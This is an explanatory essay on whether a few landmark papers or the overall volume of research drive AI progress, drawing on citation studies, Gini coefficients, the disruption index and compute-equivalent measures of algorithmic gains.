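# Whether a few influential papers or the volume of research drives AI progress

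## What the question means and how it can be measured

People who study progress in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how many of the field's papers matter. On one view, progress depends on a small number of landmark papers, which are papers that much later work builds on or that changed what the field works on. A common example is the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. On the other view, progress follows research volume, the total amount of research in a field, whether counted in papers, researchers or effort, and the landmarks are only the most visible part of it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ask whether language models' methods improved through a series of small steps or a few large ones. Much of the measured gain may come from a handful of algorithms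 that developers ran at ever larger scale, rather than from the steady stream of new algorithms that people have often pictured, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

The debate is older than AI. In *The Revolt of the Masses*, the Spanish philosopher Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science owed much of its progress to "men astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre". He meant this partly as a warning that science had become so specialized, and its methods so exact, that a person could apply them mechanically and get good results while understanding little outside one corner of one subject. Sociologists adopted the observation without his warning as the Ortega hypothesis, the view that science advances largely through the modest work of many average researchers. Cole and Cole (1972), in *The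 Ortega Hypothesis*, doubted it on evidence from physics. The rival Newton hypothesis holds that important work builds mainly on earlier important work by a small elite. It is named after Isaac Newton's remark, in a letter of 1676, that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants.

Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, point out that funders have reason to spread grants widely if the Ortega hypothesis is right, and to concentrate them on proven researchers if the Newton hypothesis is right. They compare the Ortega hypothesis to an iceberg, in which top research rests on a mass of middling work. That is a stronger claim than the one in Ortega y Gasset's passage. He says there that ordinary scientists add to the general advance, but not that the best work depends on them.

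### Size, dependence and replacement

The dispute involves at least three questions. The first is how unequal the contributions of different papers are. The second is whether the large contributions depend on many small ones. The third is whether someone else would soon have written an equivalent paper if a landmark paper had never appeared.

An invented field of 100 papers shows how much the answer can depend on what is measured. Five papers collect 152 citations each and the other 95 collect two each. The five hold 760 of the field's 950 citations, or 80%, so measured by size the answer is "few". Now suppose that each of the five needed twelve of the minor papers, with no overlap. Some of these supplied datasets or software, and others reported failures that later authors could then avoid. The five could not exist without those 60 papers, so measured by dependence the answer is "many",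 even though the citation counts are the same. Suppose also that for four of the five, a rival group had nearly the same result in draft. Without the authors who published first, the field would have lost a few months. The fifth paper had no rival, and without its authors the field might have waited decades for its result.

Conversely, contributions of equal size can still depend on a single paper. If 100 papers in a field each improve the same system by 1%, one of them may have released the software that the other 99 use.

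Replacement has been studied the longest. The American sociologist Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed to thousands of cases in which scientists had independently found the same thing. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed some 150 of them in 1922. Merton inferred from such multiple discoveries that a finding becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are looking at the problem. The strongest form of the hypothesis, quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014), is that all discoveries are "in principle, potential multiples", so a discovery made only once is what needs explaining. Wang and Barabási (2021), in *The Science of Science*, use the steamboat as an example, suggesting that it would not take long to appear once steam engines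 and boats existed.

If Merton was right, research volume is what makes a landmark paper replaceable, because it supplies the accumulated knowledge and the many investigators. A landmark could then have enormous effects and still owe little to the particular people who wrote it. But their importance also depends on how soon others would have made the same discovery. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, argue that science would have advanced in a world that followed Alonzo Church's lambda calculus of 1936 instead of Alan Turing's abstract machine, or Rosalind Franklin's account of DNA instead of James Watson and Francis Crick's. The DNA case is a weak example of independence, since Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's X-ray results. Li, Lin and Wu also grant that funding, infrastructure and collaboration affect when a breakthrough comes. A discovery that others would have made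 in six months and one that they would have made in twenty years may both have been inevitable, but losing the second would have delayed progress far longer.

### What citations can show

Most large studies of influence rely on citations, the references in which authors name the earlier work they used. Citations can indicate influence because authors have some reason to cite work that was useful to them. Authors also cite for trivial reasons, but Bornmann and colleagues argue that the resulting distortions may average out over large numbers of papers.

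The usual summary for the size question is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when all papers have the same number of citations, to 1, when one paper has them all. It is the average difference in citations between every possible pair of papers (counting each paper's zero difference from itself), divided by twice the mean number of citations per paper. The invented field has a mean of 9.5 citations and an average difference of 14.25, so its Gini coefficient is 14.25 / 19 = 0.75. A high coefficient means that citations are concentrated, but it doesn't show whether the much-cited papers could have been written without the rest.

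The main weakness of citations is that they show which papers a researcher mentioned, but not which ones the research depended on. Recognised papers also attract citations because they are already recognised, which sociologists call the Matthew effect, while a researcher may use a standard tool every day and never cite the people who made it. In *Testing the Ortega hypothesis*, MacRoberts and MacRoberts (1987) dismissed the existing citation tests of that hypothesis because of such problems, calling them artefacts of faulty data and unsupported assumptions. Bornmann and colleagues trust citations more, but concede that top papers cite a fair amount of middling work and that nobody can tell from the reference lists whether the researchers could have managed without it.

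A cleverer use of the same records is the disruption index, also called the CD index or D-index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017. It looks at what later authors cite alongside a given paper. If they cite the paper and ignore the works in its reference list, the paper seems to have displaced its predecessors; if they cite it together with those works, it seems to have extended them. The formula is

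D = (n_f − n_b) / (n_f + n_b + n_k)

where

- n_f is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references
- n_b is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references
- n_k is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means more disruption. If 60 later papers cite the paper but not its references, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the references, then D = (60 − 20) / (60 + 20 + 20) = 0.4.

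The term n_k affects the result more than it may seem to. If the 60 and the 20 stay the same but 320 papers cite only the references, D falls to 40 / 400 = 0.1, even though the paper itself is cited exactly as before. To score well, a paper has to draw attention on the scale of its most famous source, so Li and colleagues read the index as a measure of whether a paper displaces its most-cited reference, not of how new it is in absolute terms. In their data, 70% of some 41 million journal articles scored zero or less.

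The index also depends on the length of a paper's reference list. The longer the list, the more likely a later author is to cite something on it, which shifts papers from n_f to n_b and increases n_k. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, examined about 47 million publications and found that the average score drops steeply until a paper has around 30 references, then stays near zero. They found the same pattern in randomised citation networks, which contain no real disruption to detect. An influential 2019 study had reported that small teams disrupt science more than large ones, but large teams cite more, and when Huang and Xie equalised the distribution of list lengths across team sizes, large teams scored as more disruptive. Their remedy is to score a paper against one reference at a time and average the results. Since reference lists have grown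 over the years, the unadjusted index is a poor way to compare AI papers from different decades.

The index infers intellectual relationships from citations, as *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) explains, but a citation does not always reflect such a relationship. The score becomes noisier as the number of citations that do not reflect one grows.

### What measured performance can show

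AI researchers can rebuild an old system and measure it alongside a new one, which provides a kind of evidence that historians of most sciences lack.

Training a neural network means adjusting its internal numbers over many examples until its predictions improve. A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how wrong those predictions are. Compute is the amount of calculation that training takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Before the transformer, the leading type of network for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a text in order and keeps a running memory of it. A transformer lets each position in a text use information directly from other positions, so much of the work can run in parallel. Researchers run an ablation to find out what one component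 contributes. They remove the component or put back its older version, then train again and compare the results.

An improvement can be measured by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to match an old method's result. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) defines the measure using the simplest case, in which a method that reaches the same loss with half the compute has a gain of 2. Some improvements have a larger gain at larger scale.

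Gains of this kind multiply, so dividing the credit by subtraction gives different answers depending on which gain came first. Suppose a model once needed 100 units of compute and now needs 10, thanks to one change with a gain of 5 and another with a gain of 2. If the 5-fold change came first, it reduced the compute from 100 units to 20, which accounts for 80 of the 90 units saved, or 89%. If the 2-fold change came first, it reduced the compute from 100 units to 50, and the 5-fold change then reduced it to 10, which accounts for 40 of the 90 units, or 44%.

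Logarithms remove the problem because they turn multiplication into addition. In base 10, the logarithm of 10 is 1, which is the sum of the logarithms of 5 (0.70) and 2 (0.30), whatever order the steps came in. The 5-fold change therefore gets about 70% of the credit and the 2-fold change about 30%. These percentages are called log shares. Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of about 7-fold for the transformer, compared with roughly 20,000-fold for all the improvements in training methods over nine years. Since log(7) / log(20,000) is about 0.2, the transformer's log share was about a fifth. The calculation assumes that gains multiply, but Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements they tested together produced less than the product of their separate gains, so log shares are better read as approximate.

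The main weakness of measured performance is that it credits only what the chosen measure counts. Gundlach and colleagues note that some changes barely reduce the FLOP needed for a given loss but make training more stable, and that others save time and energy without changing the number of operations. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, think the main contribution of model design may have been to make very large amounts of compute usable, by stopping big training runs from breaking down or running out of memory. An experiment on small models, which seldom break in those ways, will miss most of that contribution.

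Other measures have problems too. Benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do, go out of date quickly, and developers can tune a model to them without making it more useful. Records of old models are also incomplete. Epoch AI collected estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls, with error bars running from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Controlled ablations are much cleaner, but they measure the contributions of components rather than papers. If three groups developed a component over five years, an ablation gives one figure for their combined work and leaves out the failed attempts from which they learned what to build.

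## Whether important papers build on important papers

If the Newton hypothesis is right, important papers should mainly cite other important papers. The sociologists Jonathan Cole of Columbia University and Stephen Cole of the State University of New York checked this for physics in *The Ortega Hypothesis*, published in *Science* in 1972.

The Coles presented the rival view as a common belief among historians and philosophers of science. Hoerman and Nowicke (1995), in *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, traced its name to Jonathan Cole, who set out the idea in his 1969 dissertation and called it the Ortega hypothesis a year later. He illustrated it with the passage from Ortega y Gasset, but did not mark that he had left out the warning about mechanical research. Ortega y Gasset counted all modern scientists among the masses, because they were specialists, rather than dividing them into an elite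 and the rest. The Coles' results therefore bear on a widespread belief about science more than on his book.

### Physics in 1972

The Coles took the most-cited paper of each of 84 university physicists and looked up the authors whose work those papers cited. They recorded where the cited authors worked, how often other scientists cited them and whether they had won awards. Nintil, a blog about how science is organised, gives the main figures:

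- 60% of the citations went to physicists in the top nine departments, who made up 21% of all physicists.
- 43% went to physicists with more than 60 citations of their own, a group of about 8%.
- 70% went to physicists with at least one award, who made up 26%.

Each group received roughly three to five times its share. But by the same figures, 57% of the citations went to physicists with 60 citations or fewer, and 40% went to physicists outside the nine departments. The Coles put the share of cited work from outside the elite at only 15% to 20%, so the answer depends a good deal on who counts as elite. They also classified authors rather than papers, so a minor paper by an eminent physicist counted as elite work.

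A second test began with the ten most-cited papers in *Physical Review*, a leading physics journal, and gave the same result. In *The Ortega Hypothesis*, the Coles also tested less successful papers and found that even those of minor significance drew disproportionately on eminent physicists. They took this as further support, since it suggested that everyone built on elite work. The same pattern would also appear if physicists of every rank tended to cite well-known names.

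Most physics papers attracted little attention. In the 1966 *Science Citation Index*, 80% of the articles that *Physical Review* published in 1963 received four citations or fewer, and 47% received one or none. That index covered a single year, so lifetime totals would be higher.

The Coles tentatively concluded from these results that science might advance just as fast with fewer scientists. According to Nintil, this would have meant halving the number of physics doctorates each year. The Coles expected the objection that important papers still used some work from outside the elite. They answered that lesser-known scientists have many "functional equivalents", meaning other people who could have done the same work. Murray Gell-Mann, a leading theorist of subatomic particles, would be much harder to replace than someone he cited once. Another objection was that ordinary scientists also train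 the great ones. The Coles replied that the elite mostly trains itself. Nine universities had awarded the doctorates of 80% of American Nobel laureates. Their main worry was that a smaller profession might lead some of the brightest students to choose other careers.

Dixon (1972) was less cautious in *Shoddy research*, a column in *The Spectator*, writing that the Coles had "demolished" the idea that humble research paves the way for genius. Dixon added that nobody except the authors read many of these papers. Citation counts cannot establish this, since people read many papers that they never cite.

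Green soon repeated the test in criminology, as did Oromaner in American sociology, and both got the same findings as the Coles, according to Kretschmer and Müller. They also point out that all of this work rested on the assumption that citations adequately measure quality or influence. These early tests mostly used small samples from single disciplines.

### Four areas of science in 2003

Bornmann and colleagues used far more data, about 868,000 articles and conference papers that 6,578 journals published in 2003. They traced some 9.8 million references from these to papers published since 1996 and counted each cited paper's citations over the five years after its publication. Then they sorted the citing and cited papers into six classes by citation rank, from the top 1% to the bottom half.

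Bornmann and colleagues sorted both the citing and the cited papers by citation rank, which let them compare three predictions. Under the Newton hypothesis, top papers should cite top-1% work more often than middling papers do. Under the Ortega hypothesis, as they framed it, top and middling papers should cite middling work equally often. The Ecclesiastes hypothesis, which Stephen Turner and Daryl Chubin proposed in 1976, treats scientific advances as largely a matter of luck. It predicts no systematic link between a paper's citation rank and the rank of the papers it cites.

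The Newton prediction held in all four areas of science. In higher-ranked papers, a larger share of the references went to top-1% papers and a smaller share to middling ones. The size of the difference and the quality of the data varied across the areas.

| Area | Papers from 2003 | References traced | Share of references the database covered | Share of traced references, from all papers, going to the top 1% | Difference between top and lesser papers |
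|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 248,812 | 3.8 million | 43% | Over 20% | Large |
| Health sciences | 210,758 | 2.4 million | 31% | Over 20% | Large |
| Physical sciences | 366,974 | 3.3 million | 31% | Under 20% | Much smaller |
| Social sciences | 41,095 | 0.3 million | 3% | Under 10% | Smallest |

The fifth column needs some care because top-1% papers are by definition the most cited, so they will receive far more than 1% of all references whichever hypothesis is true. The evidence for the Newton hypothesis is the difference in the last column. Bornmann and colleagues show that difference in graphs without giving numbers for each class. Nintil reads the life-science graph as showing that over half of the references in top-1% papers were to other top-1% papers.

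Ordinary work can still play a large role even when there is a clear difference of this kind. Suppose 40 of every 100 references in top papers are to top-1% work, compared with only 20 in middling papers. The Newton prediction holds, but the other 60 references in the top papers are to work outside the top 1%. The Ortega prediction fails in this example because it requires top and middling papers to cite middling work equally, which is stricter than claiming that top research needs some middling work.

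Bornmann and colleagues offer two explanations for the weaker result in the physical and social sciences. The database covered some areas poorly, especially the social sciences, where only 3% of references were to journals it indexed. Some areas may also be more fragmented, with schools that rarely build on one another's work. They conclude that middling research matters more in the physical and social sciences than in the life and health sciences.

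That is relevant to AI because the study counts computer science as one of the ten subject areas in the physical sciences. But it gives no separate result for computer science or AI, and AI research in 2003 was very different from today's. The sample also came from journals, while AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences. The result for the physical sciences is only a loose guide to AI, and it is one of the weaker results for the Newton hypothesis.

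### Influence that citations miss

Michael and Barbara MacRoberts argued that reference lists are too incomplete to support such conclusions. Nintil illustrates their point with a paper that draws on ten earlier ones and cites them all. A later paper relies on the same knowledge but cites only the paper that drew on the ten, so the ten gain no citations from it. If many authors do this, influence will look more concentrated than it is.

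Reference lists can omit work that influenced a paper, as some do in the literature on the Ortega hypothesis itself. Hoerman and Nowicke found 26 documents that used the exact term, and 12 of them cited none of the works in which the Coles had introduced it. Most of their authors had cited the Coles on the subject before, but a study that relied on those 12 reference lists would have missed the Coles' influence.

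Much of the influence that citations miss may come from people who supply tools. Hoerman and Nowicke quote one participant in the dispute who argued that many "mediocre" scientists work on instruments or in applied fields, where their contributions are vital but seldom cited. Data and methods can also go uncited once everyone uses them.

Famous work can go uncited too, and the best reply rests on this. Nintil gives the example of PCR, a standard technique for copying DNA. Its inventors already have a great many citations, and they would have far more if every paper that mentioned PCR cited them. If most missing citations are of this kind, filling them in would make the counts more unequal. Nintil expects this but calls it an assumption that needs testing. The Coles' conclusion would fail if the missing influences were important, were spread more widely than the recorded ones, and came from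 people who would have been hard to replace. Nintil also thinks that modern authors fail to cite only a small share of the work that influenced them, a judgement based on reading thousands of papers, not on a count.

Reference lists also contain works that had little influence. Nicolaisen's *Citation Analysis* reviews several attempts to measure how many. Moravcsik and Murugesan classified 706 references in 30 theoretical physics articles from *Physical Review*, the journal the Coles had used, and judged 41% of them nonessential. Chubin and Moitra applied their own categories to 43 physics articles from about the same time and judged 20% nonessential. The gap suggests that the share depends partly on who classifies the references. If authors tend to choose famous papers when a reference is only a courtesy, the references that mattered would go to the elite less often than the totals suggest.

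Some authors may not have read what they cite. The Coles gave the wrong page numbers for their quotation from Ortega y Gasset, and Hoerman and Nowicke found the same wrong numbers in five other papers. A later author misstated the book's title as *The Revolution of the Masses*, and others copied that too. Copied errors suggest that an author hasn't read the source, but they don't prove it. Eugene Garfield, who created the *Science Citation Index*, appears to have consulted the book and still gave the Coles' page numbers in a later article.

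These habits weaken the Coles' study more than the one by Bornmann and colleagues. The Coles compared the elite's share of citations with its share of physicists, so copying or favouring famous references would have raised their figures. Bornmann and colleagues compared top papers with lesser ones. A habit that all authors share would affect both groups, so it would not explain why top papers cite top work more.

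### Whether authors cite what is easiest to find

Top work might also attract citations because it is easier to find. Well-known papers come up in conversation and on other people's reference lists, and the Matthew effect adds to their lead. The Coles had some evidence that reputation did not fully explain the citations. Nintil reports that they compared physicists who had won the Nobel Prize between 1957 and 1961 with others who would win it between 1961 and 1965. In the 1961 index, the future winners averaged 62 citations and the existing winners 42, so the prize itself could not explain the high counts. But the future winners may already have been famous among physicists, and the comparison cannot separate that fame from the quality of their work.

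As a different check, Bornmann and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the nearly 1.2 million references to papers from 2002. Authors who published in 2003 had mostly written their papers by the end of 2002, so they could not have known which 2002 papers would become highly cited. The results barely changed, which is good evidence that authors were not simply citing papers that already had many citations.

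The finding doesn't rule out other explanations. An author in 2003 could not know a new paper's future citation count, but could recognise a famous name or a prestigious journal. A hit paper from 2003 could also have sent its readers to the 2002 papers it cited and helped to make them highly cited, since the counts for 2002 papers included citations up to 2007. Where many researchers work on the same topic, their papers receive many citations and also cite one another, which would connect highly cited papers even if none of them was especially important. Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that large research programmes may cite their own work heavily.

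### Whether the other research was dispensable

Even if citations recorded influence perfectly, the Coles' conclusion about the number of scientists would not follow, because the share of a paper's references that go to obscure work doesn't show how much the paper depended on that work. An obscure report that supplied a paper's data may be only one of its 20 references.

The argument about functional equivalents has a similar gap. Nintil illustrates it with three top researchers and 100 others. Each top researcher writes a paper that cites ten papers by the others, so 30 of the 100 contribute and 70 go uncited. In principle the field could lose those 70 and get the same three papers, but nobody knows beforehand which 70 they will be. If a funder cut 70 people at random, only nine of the 30 contributors would remain on average. The Coles could answer that the remaining scientists would take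 over the missing work, but only 30 of the 100 would be left. Even if any one scientist can be replaced, it doesn't follow that the field can lose 70 at once. The example also assumes that the 30 learned nothing from the other 70, including from their failures.

Testing whether fewer scientists would be enough requires a period when their number changed. Stephen Cole later studied such a period with a different co-author. In *Little science, big science revisited*, Cole and Meyer (1985) followed new assistant professors in American physics departments between 1963 and 1975, when hiring rose sharply and then fell. The share of each year's recruits whose published work was cited at least once within three years of appointment stayed roughly constant. They concluded that the number of physicists able to contribute rises in proportion to the number who enter the field, and that the evidence did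 not support the 1972 suggestion that the number of scientists could be cut without slowing progress.

A physicist needed only one citation to be counted, so the finding does not show that the number of great physicists grows at the same rate. Nintil quotes Cole and Meyer's finding that 45% of the physicists hired between 1963 and 1965 received no citations over 11 years. If departments could have recognised that 45% in advance, they could have hired far fewer people and lost very little cited work. But when hiring fell and departments could be more selective, the share of recruits with cited work did not rise. Either the departments could not tell who would succeed, or the shortage of jobs had driven some of the best candidates into other careers, as the Coles had feared in 1972.

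## How unequally citations are spread across AI papers

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky have disagreed since 2008 about whether AI progress is unusually "lumpy", meaning that it comes in a few large advances instead of many small ones. Yudkowsky thought a single AI system might improve so fast that it would outstrip the rest of the world, a scenario they both call "foom". Hanson replied that this would take an exceptionally large step by one team, and that in most fields small steps have produced most of the value of innovation.

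In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Yudkowsky claimed it as evidence for his side in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned partly from expert human games and used two neural networks, one to propose moves and one to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero had one network, learned only by playing against itself, and was better than any human after three days. Yudkowsky argued that DeepMind had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go, simplified the design and got a stronger player. He also stressed how quickly Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to playing far beyond human level, which took about two years.

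Hanson answered that one big result in AI should hardly change anyone's estimate of how large AI advances usually are, just as one big earthquake should hardly change estimates of how large earthquakes usually are. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. In March 2018 he proposed a test using existing data. Larger advances tend to attract more citations, so if AI advances in larger steps than other fields, its citations should be spread more unequally. He expected citations in recent machine learning to be about as unequal as in other fields.

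### The curve that most fields share

The test needs a normal level of inequality to compare AI with. Hanson relied on a finding that goes back to *Universality of citation distributions* by Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008). They counted citations to articles, mostly from 1999, in 14 disciplines. Articles in developmental biology averaged 39 citations and those in aerospace engineering fewer than six, and articles with 100 citations were about 50 times more common in developmental biology. But when Radicchi and colleagues divided each article's count by the average for its discipline and year, the 14 distributions almost coincided. An article's chance of getting three times its discipline's average was about the same in every discipline.

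The shared curve is close to a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the citation counts form a bell curve. A wider bell curve means more unequal citations. Its variance was about 1.3 for all the disciplines together, which corresponds to a Gini coefficient of 0.58. The separate disciplines had variances from 1.0 to 1.8, or Gini coefficients of about 0.52 to 0.66. Cybernetics, the discipline nearest to AI, had 704 articles and a variance of 1.3.

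The agreement is looser than Hanson's argument suggests. *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011) repeated the comparison for 184 fields. If every field followed the same curve, about 10% of each field's articles would belong to the overall top 10% after rescaling. The actual share ranged from 7% in crystallography to 14% in the study of paper and wood. It was not between 9% and 11% in 55 fields, compared with about 13 fields expected by chance. Much of the mismatch came from uncited articles, which Radicchi and colleagues had left out. With uncited articles excluded, 23 of 176 fields fell outside that range, compared with about 14 expected by chance.

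Some mismatch between fields' citation curves is useful for Hanson's test, because the test could never come out against him if every field had exactly the same curve whatever its research was like. Waltman and colleagues suggest that the mismatch may reflect real differences in how unequal the impact of papers is, as the test has to assume.

### The figures for AI

The best data on AI come from *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (Ma, Yao et al., 2025), a study of 60,406 papers from seven leading conferences held between 2014 and 2024. NeurIPS and ICLR specialise in machine learning, AAAI and IJCAI cover AI more broadly, and ACL, EMNLP and NAACL cover language processing. The Gini coefficient of citations for a single conference in a single year was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8.

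NeurIPS often had one of the most unequal spreads of citations, and IJCAI consistently had the most equal. IJCAI papers were also cited much less, averaging 37 citations, with 0.17% of them reaching 1,000. NeurIPS papers averaged 127, and 283 of them, or 1.5%, had reached 1,000. At most of these conferences, citations were spread most evenly around 2019 to 2021 and became more concentrated again afterwards.

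A broader measure does show a rise in inequality. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, examined 7.2 million papers from all of computer science. They found that the Gini coefficient for citations to all papers cited in a given year, whatever their age, climbed from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 after 2017, then fell slightly. That could happen without any change in how citations are spread among a single year's conference papers, for example if authors increasingly cited a few older papers.

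A Gini coefficient is hard to picture, but under a lognormal distribution it can be converted into the share of citations that the top papers receive. The two formulas are

G = 2Φ(σ/√2) − 1

S(p) = Φ(σ − z)

where

- G is the Gini coefficient
- σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the citation counts
- S(p) is the share of all citations that goes to the top fraction p of papers
- Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below x
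- z is the point on that bell curve with a fraction p above it, which is 2.326 for the top 1% and 1.282 for the top 10%.

Take a Gini coefficient of 0.7. The first formula gives Φ(σ/√2) = 0.85, so σ/√2 is 1.036 and σ is 1.466. The top 1% of papers then receive Φ(1.466 − 2.326) = Φ(−0.860), or about 19% of citations. The top 10% receive Φ(1.466 − 1.282) = Φ(0.184), or about 57%. Small differences in the coefficient matter a good deal at the very top:

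| Gini coefficient | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 12% | 44% |
| 0.6 | 13% | 46% |
| 0.7 | 19% | 57% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 70% |

The formulas fit at least one set of real data well. In *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026) measured how citations are spread across the articles of individual leading scientists. The average Gini coefficient was 0.81. At that value, the formulas predict that the top 1% of a scientist's articles receive 32% of the citations and the top 10% receive 72%. The actual averages were 30% and 71%.

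### How other fields compare

One year of a journal is the closest match to one year of a conference. *Universality of citation distributions for academic institutions and journals* (Chatterjee, Ghosh and Chakrabarti, 2014) calculated Gini coefficients for 30 well-known journals in physics, chemistry, biology and medicine, and for the yearly output of 42 universities and research institutes.

Other computer science conferences are also a good comparison. *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (Sankaralingam, 2025) lists the share of citations that went to the ten most-cited papers at each of ten computer systems conferences held in 2017. At ISCA, a computer architecture conference, those ten papers were 19% of the total and had 74% of the citations after four years. At the other nine conferences, the top ten papers had between 47% and 68%. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems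 Papers* (2023) reports a mean of 55 citations over five years and a median of 23 for about 2,100 papers from many conferences. The lognormal formulas can convert both the top-ten shares and this gap between mean and median into approximate Gini coefficients.

*The skewness of computer science* (Franceschet, 2009) covered the whole discipline, using journal articles and conference papers from 1999 and about ten years of citations to them.

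| Papers | Gini coefficient | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One AI conference, one year | Mostly 0.6 to 0.8 | Ma and colleagues |
| One journal, one year | 0.58 on average | Chatterjee and colleagues |
| One university or institute, one year | 0.66 on average | Chatterjee and colleagues |
| One discipline, one year, cited articles only | About 0.58 | Radicchi and colleagues |
| One computer systems conference, 2017 | About 0.4 to 0.7, and under 0.6 for nine of ten | Sankaralingam |
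| Computer systems conferences together | About 0.65 | *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* |
| Computer science journal articles, 1999 | 0.73 | Franceschet |
| Computer science conference papers, 1999 | 0.88 | Franceschet |

The last two figures are high partly because 21% of the journal articles and 56% of the conference papers had no citations. If uncited papers make up a fraction u of the total, the Gini coefficient is u plus (1 − u) times the coefficient for the cited papers alone. This formula gives a coefficient of about 0.66 for Franceschet's cited journal articles and about 0.73 for the cited conference papers. Franceschet also observed that citations are more equal within one journal or conference than across the whole discipline, so these figures are too high to use as a baseline for a single AI conference.

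Compared with the fairer benchmarks, citations seem somewhat more unequally spread at AI conferences. Most of the AI conferences' range lies above the journal average, although journals varied so much (by about 0.15 either side of the average) that many fall within that range. Size and variety may explain part of the difference. The systems conferences had only a few dozen papers each, and the coefficient was higher when papers from many of them were combined. NeurIPS publishes thousands of papers a year on topics of very unequal popularity, so it resembles the combined set more than any single systems conference.

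*Skewness of citation impact data and covariates of citation distributions* (Bornmann and Leydesdorff, 2016) analysed about three million articles from 1990, 2000 and 2010. The top 10% of articles from 2010 had received nearly half of the citations by the end of 2014, ranging from 41% in the agricultural sciences to 69% in the humanities. The share was 58% for articles from 1990, which had had much longer to collect citations. An AI conference with a Gini coefficient of 0.7, and so a top-10% share of about 57%, would not be unusual.

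Hanson's prediction is therefore fairly accurate for the typical AI conference and less accurate at the upper end of the range. At a coefficient of 0.8, the top 1% of papers would receive about 30% of citations, compared with 12% on the curve that Radicchi and colleagues found.

### How the number of papers affects the result

One problem with comparisons like these is that the Gini coefficient depends on how many papers and citations there are, even if researchers' citing habits are the same. Kim, Adolph and colleagues (2020), in *The Influence of Changing Marginals on Measures of Inequality in Scholarly Citations*, showed this with a simulation that sorted imaginary papers into four ranks, with 1% at the top, then 9%, 20% and 70%. A later author was four times as likely to cite a given paper as a paper in the rank below, so a top paper was 64 times as likely to be cited as a bottom one.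 With these odds fixed, they increased the numbers of papers and citations to match the real growth of several fields, and the Gini coefficient fell.

Because citations come in whole numbers, the Gini coefficient is higher when papers receive few citations on average. In the data that Kim and colleagues used, articles in mathematics and computer science received an average of 1.4 citations within two years. At that average, the odds in the simulation would leave about half the papers with no citations, and the Gini coefficient would be about 0.76. At an average of 100 citations, nearly every paper would have some and the coefficient would be about 0.63, even with the same preferences among authors.

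Kim and colleagues corrected for this by drawing random samples with the same number of papers and citations for every field and year. With 30,000 of each, citation inequality was nearly the same in health, the social sciences, and mathematics and computer science, though slightly higher in the last field. This is the fairest version of Hanson's comparison so far, and it mostly supports his view. But it covers only journal articles up to 2014, so it leaves out AI conference papers and the years the argument is about.

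Ma and colleagues made no such correction. The effect should be small for papers cited as often as the ones they studied, which averaged 109 citations by late 2025. But they calculated the coefficients from year-by-year citation records, and a recent paper may have few citations in any one year. Nearly half of IJCAI's 2024 papers had no citations in a one-year count. The dip in inequality around 2019 to 2021 may also not reflect a change in citation habits, because the conferences were growing quickly then and growth alone can lower the coefficient.

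### Whether citations reflect the size of an advance

Hanson himself pointed out a more basic weakness, which is that a paper's citations might depend on its rank in the field and not on the size of its advance. The best paper of the year might be a thousand times as valuable as the average paper in one field and only three times as valuable in another. The two fields would still have the same citation curve if authors in both cited the best paper most, the second-best next and so on. Hanson thought this would be a surprising coincidence and wanted clear evidence that the size of advances varied between fields.

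It may be less surprising than he thought. A later paper can cite an earlier one only once, however much it owes to it, and authors fill their reference lists even in years without a major advance. Both would make fields look more alike than they are. The Matthew effect and authors' connections, which *Beyond Content* (Jie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found useful for predicting citations at AI conferences, further weaken the link between citations and influence.

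By 2019 Hanson had come close to conceding the point. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview with AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, he called the lumpiness of citations "field independent" and allowed that fields might still differ "in some more fundamental sense". If so, we should expect an ordinary citation curve from AI whether its advances are large or small, so finding one is weak evidence for either side.

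In the lognormal example with a Gini coefficient of 0.7, the top 1% of papers receive 19% of citations. If a paper's value is proportional to its citations, they also contribute 19% of the value. If value grows with the square of citations, so that a paper with ten times the citations is worth a hundred times as much, σ doubles and their share rises to about 73%. If value grows with the square root, σ halves and their share falls to about 6%. The same citation counts can therefore support either view, and nobody has established how citations convert to value in AI.

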